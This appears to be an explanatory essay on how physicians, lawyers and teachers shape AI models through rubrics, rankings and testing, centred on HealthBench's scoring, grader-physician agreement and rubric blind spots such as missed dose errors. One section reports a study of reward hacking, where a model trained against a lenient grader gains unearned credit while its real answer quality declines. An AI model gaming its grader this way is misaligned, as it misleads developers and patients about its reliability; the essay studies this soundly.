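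| Ranks outputs | A lawyer picks the better of two draft contracts | Trains the model towards what experts prefer, or reports how often they prefer it |
| Writes a rubric | A doctor lists what an answer about chest pain should contain | Scores answers, and may use the scores in training |
| Tests for dangerous failures | A doctor tries to get the model to recommend an overdose | Corrects the failure and adds it to later tests |
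| Advises on behaviour policy | A psychiatrist comments on how the model should respond to delusions | Revises the policy, then trains and tests against it |

An example answer shows the model one good response. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, can score any number of responses, including ones no expert will read. A doctor can therefore use a rubric to apply her judgement to thousands of answers with little effort, but anything she overlooks when writing it will affect all their scores.

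### From a criterion to a score

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, is a medical rubric test with 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations came from language models and others from people trying to make a model fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so they don't represent what patients usually ask.

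Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) explains that each criterion describes something an answer should or shouldn't do and carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, then reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

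Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever, and a doctor writes three criteria:

- tells the parent to get urgent medical care (+5);
- asks how the baby is feeding (+3);
- suggests a dose of medicine without asking the baby's weight (−4).

An answer that recommends urgent care but also suggests a dose meets the first and third criteria. It earns 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, or 12.5%. Without the dose, it would score 5 out of 8.

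The weights matter as much as the criteria. If the doctor had given the careless dose −10, the same answer would have scored below zero. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival test, criticises HealthBench because HealthBench's physicians set weights without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. On a long rubric, points for good content can also offset a dangerous error. An answer that earns all 40 positive points but loses 10 for the error still scores 75%.

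### How far the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. It collected 60,896 judgements from 186 of the physicians on whether particular answers met these criteria. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, which combines how often a grader's verdicts are right with how many it misses, averaged over "met" and "not met". A perfect grader scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73 depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

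Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that matching doctors is not the same as being right. They looked at 5,105 cases where the criterion was that the answer contained no factual error. Two clinicians and GPT-4.1 judged each case.

| | GPT-4.1 found no error | GPT-4.1 found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians found no error | 3,175 | 221 |
| The clinicians disagreed | 1,050 | 208 |
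| Both clinicians found an error | 246 | 205 |

All three agreed in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. Even if all those verdicts are correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, because nobody established the correct verdict in the other cases.

The bottom row is the most worrying for safety. Both clinicians found an error in 451 answers, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of them, or 55%. The overall agreement rate can be high despite this because most answers in the sample seemed accurate, so even a grader that approved everything would agree with the clinicians most of the time. Newer graders may do better, but a developer would need to check them on answers that contain errors.

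Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce the disagreement, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem arose. OpenAI could therefore get more consistent verdicts by writing fuller conversations, although missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the disagreement. Real patients also leave things out, so fuller conversations might make the test less realistic.

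### From a score to changed behaviour

A score changes a model only if the developer uses it in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If four answers about the feverish baby score 0, 12.5%, 62.5% and 100%, their average is about 44%, so training makes answers like the last two more likely and answers like the first two less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model learns to answer in ways that score well.

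In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that physicians' feedback becomes rubrics that help its researchers measure progress, but does not say whether it trains on HealthBench. Other researchers do train on it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training small models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing them on the other 1,000. This split prevents a model from doing well by memorising the test, but the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both sets, so anything they overlooked is likely to be missing from both.

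Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and model testing, show how training on rubrics can go wrong in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and compared the grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. All three rejected 39% of the credit GPT-4o-mini had newly awarded early in training, and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, or for a point the answer merely implied.

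The trained model's HealthBench score rose for 200 training steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a better grader, the share of rejected credit stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising. A company that saves money on the grader can therefore waste the experts' work, because its own training scores will keep rising after the model has stopped improving.

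Even with the better grader, the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant than the original's. AI judges that used the rubric rated the trained model above the original, while judges without the rubric did the reverse. Language models had written these rubrics and included no negative criteria, so adding a claim could raise an answer's score but never lower it. Penalties written by a doctor should reduce this problem, provided she anticipates the errors the model will make.

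### Errors that no criterion covers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics detect an error. They took a model's answers to questions from HealthBench and two similar tests, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each answer, and scored both versions. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

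In all three tests, the most common result was a tie. On a scale where 1 means the original always scores higher than the version with an inserted error and 0.5 is no better than chance, HealthBench's rubrics reached 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test of clinicians' own tasks, was close to chance. It has about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's 11, so an inserted error is less likely to affect any criterion its physicians wrote.

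Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers agreed that getting the dose right mattered. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not noticeably change the score. A doctor writing criteria about a child's fever will probably think of the emergency a model might miss, but she can't list every wrong number it might give.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against outside sources, which is closer to verification. In 380 pairs whose rubric scores had tied, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had established that the originals were free of errors. The study shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that an answer is free of such errors. It doesn't measure how often models make them, because the researchers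 inserted the errors themselves.

### Current scores and whose practice counts

On 26 June 2026, the three models on LLMReference's *HealthBench* page scored between 55.8 and 57.0 out of 100, with a preview of GPT-5.6 at the top. These scores are adjusted for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 61 without the adjustment on Farrow and colleagues' sample of 500 questions. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest a large improvement on this test.

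Average scores also hide bad answers. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than their average.

Length may also help explain why models outscore doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 beat physicians' answers on HealthBench. In *WHBench* (2026), a test about women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. A doctor who gives a patient only the two most important points may lose marks for omitting the other six, though the patient may be more likely to remember the shorter answer.

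Critics disagree about whether physicians' rubrics follow clinical guidelines too closely or not closely enough. In 2025, Kenyan researchers Mutisya and colleagues argued that HealthBench relies on expert opinion over stronger evidence, neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western clinical practice. They proposed criteria based on clinical guidelines, including Kenya's, but did not run a test, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

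Kaul and Khurshid make nearly the opposite complaint about HealthBench Professional. They traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a guideline or similar document, whereas studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. That gap reflects some good judgement as well as poor care. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose ankles had swollen as a side effect of one of her heart drugs. Her doctor stopped that drug and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. An AI tool that based its answer on guidelines recommended increasing the diuretic.

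A test can allow for both criticisms by showing where each criterion comes from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every medical criterion to a passage in one of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and other documents. A Kenyan hospital could then find and replace the criteria that rest on foreign guidelines, and a cardiologist could object to a particular passage.

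Local tests can also score answers differently. *ClinConsensus* (2026), with 2,500 cases from Chinese practice, requires an answer to meet enough of its criteria at once to reach a threshold, so strong points can less easily make up for a serious omission. A model trained mainly to do well on HealthBench could do worse in China without its developer noticing.

### How law and teaching compare

Lawyers have written rubrics on a similar scale. *PRBench* (2025) contains more than 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with over 19,000 criteria. The models tested at the time often reached conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which is a serious fault in legal work because a judge has to be able to follow the argument.

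Legal answers depend on place even more than medical ones do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes LexRubric, with 12,337 criteria for Chinese legal work, and LP-Eval, a smaller test based on judgments of the EU's courts. A model that does well on either could still give bad advice about a lease in Ohio. The survey also reports that models that judge answers became about 27% more accurate when they used criteria written by experts instead of by AI, so paying lawyers to write the criteria seems worthwhile.

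For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses but not schoolteachers. Other professionals then ranked the AI's work against a human's without knowing which was which. In 2025 the best models were approaching the experts' quality.

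Ranking avoids one weakness of HealthBench, because an expert who compares two contracts can object to a flaw that nobody thought to put in a rubric. But a ranking gives the developer less information about what to fix. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks along with an automated grader. Using the grader is cheaper than asking professionals, but it may not detect everything they would.

Teaching presents a different problem because good teachers disagree about method. Google based its criteria for LearnLM on five principles from research on learning. The model should encourage active learning, avoid overloading the pupil, adapt to her, stimulate her curiosity and help her think about how she learns. In a December 2024 report, the LearnLM team explained that it wanted schools and developers to be able to choose the approach, so it trained the model to follow instructions about teaching, such as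 "don't give away the answer", rather than one definition of good teaching.

This leaves teachers more authority than a fixed rubric would, but only if the company building the classroom product lets them change the instructions. General principles can also have side effects. A model trained to encourage active learning might well keep asking questions for too long, as LearnLM did in the British classroom trial.

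### Clinicians and people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking or excessive attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's responses, rated their safety or gave general advice.

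OpenAI trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and suggest professional help. The company also expanded access to crisis lines and began moving some sensitive conversations to safer models. In one sample conversation, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The new model acknowledges his fear, tells him no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a friend, a professional or a crisis line.

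OpenAI reports three sets of results, and clinicians produced only one of them.

| | Clinicians' ratings: undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | OpenAI's automated test: share of acceptable responses, earlier GPT-5 and new model | OpenAI's estimate for real conversations: unacceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 27% and 92% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer | 77% and 91% | 65% fewer |
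| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer | 50% and 97% | About 80% fewer |

The clinicians' figures are the most independent of the three and show the smallest improvement. They found about 39% fewer undesired responses about psychosis or mania from the new model than from GPT-4o. The smaller improvement doesn't prove that the clinicians were stricter than OpenAI's automated test, because the two evaluations compared the new model with different predecessors and both used deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI did not publish how many of the new model's responses the clinicians found undesirable, so their figures don't show how much of the problem remains.

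Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. They could reasonably differ over how directly to contradict a delusion, for example, or how soon to mention a crisis line. Unlike a therapist, who can adjust to each patient, a developer has to settle on one policy for everyone. OpenAI does not explain how it resolved these disagreements.

The comparison with GPT-4o also can't show how much the clinicians contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways. To measure that, OpenAI would need to compare the new model with a version trained without the clinicians' material. OpenAI also didn't follow users to see whether more of them sought help.

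### What power the experts have

OpenAI, not the medical profession, chooses the members of its physician network, so they speak only for themselves. OpenAI's staff also set the agenda. By the company's account, it defines a problem and starts to measure it before reviewing its definitions and policies with outside experts. The experts can suggest changes, but OpenAI decides which to adopt.

OpenAI does not say in either of its accounts of this work whether it pays the clinicians, what they may publish or whether they can block a release. A clinician on a hospital's purchasing committee may have less technical influence, but she can vote against the tool. OpenAI could publish its advisers' objections, or agree to delay a release if most of the advisers considered it unsafe. Without such a commitment, the company can truthfully say it consulted 170 experts whether or not it took their advice.

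The network also does a large amount of routine work. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. With about 260 physicians, that averages about 2,700 each, so a typical member's work may be more like grading than advising.

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI supply this labour to AI developers by recruiting doctors, lawyers, teachers and others, usually as contractors, to write tasks, answers and criteria. In October 2025, Mercor said that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them an average of more than $85 an hour, or over $1.5 million a day in total. That comes to about $50 per contractor per day, or a little over half an hour's work, which suggests that most did little or no work on a given day.

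The pay for contract work attracts people with relevant knowledge, and part-time hours let them keep practising. But a contractor depends on the company for the next task, and often signs a confidentiality agreement. If a doctor finds that a model gives dangerous advice about a drug, she can report it to the client, but may not be free to warn colleagues who use the same model. That restriction conflicts with stewardship, which includes reporting faults.

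Outsiders have more influence when a company publishes its materials. OpenAI released HealthBench's rubrics and the physicians' individual verdicts, which let Kaul and Khurshid work out what GPT-4.1 had missed. But OpenAI uses the tests it developed with mental-health clinicians only internally, so independent psychiatrists can't examine them in the same way.

### The teachers' academy

Teachers have a large organisation that could negotiate with AI companies on their behalf. In July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York affiliate. According to K-12 Dive, the academy aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten nationally. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million over five years (Klein, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*), which is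 less than $60 per teacher.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, argues in Education International's *United States* (2025) that educators must make sure AI serves students. Students and schools will use AI products whether or not the union helps shape them, and many teachers have had no training. A union can gather complaints from thousands of classrooms and take them to a company that would ignore a single teacher.

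The danger is capture, where a body that should speak for a profession comes to serve the companies it deals with. These companies sell products to schools, and training they fund may lead teachers to treat those products as the normal choice. The union may also hesitate to criticise a company that funds its courses, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet.

Medicine has long had this problem with drug companies that fund doctors' education. The American body that accredits the courses bars companies from controlling their content. A similar problem may now be emerging with AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that research done in the product can count towards the continuing education required of American doctors.

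The academy would be easier to trust if it published its funding agreements, let teachers without ties to the companies write the courses, and taught members when not to use the sponsors' products. Even then, it would mainly train teachers to use the models. A course on writing prompts gives teachers no say in how a model marks essays. For that, the union would also have to secure a role in testing the model or setting its criteria.

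### Better scores and better care

OpenAI has used more than rubric scores to assess its health work. In a comparison it reported in June 2026, physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physician-written ones and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. Separately, OpenAI's automated monitors flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer of ChatGPT's health responses than two months earlier.

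These results make it likely that the answers improved, but OpenAI ran both assessments, and its monitors can count only the errors they recognise. A good answer may also fail to help a patient if she misunderstands it, ignores the advice to see a doctor, or has no doctor nearby. The tool that Penda's clinicians helped to design improved their notes but did not clearly improve their patients' health.

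Few researchers check whether medical AI's advice leads to good results. Kaul and Khurshid examined a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 claimed to involve treatment. In 702 of those, researchers did not base the right answer on what happened to patients. Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on records of real treatments and their results.

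Records of patient outcomes can also mislead. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a good drug can appear to do harm. Records also can't settle questions of tact or how much risk a patient should accept. The judgement of clinicians and patients remains the best available standard for those questions. But for a question such as whether a drug prevents strokes, counting how many patients had strokes is much better than asking a panel of physicians.
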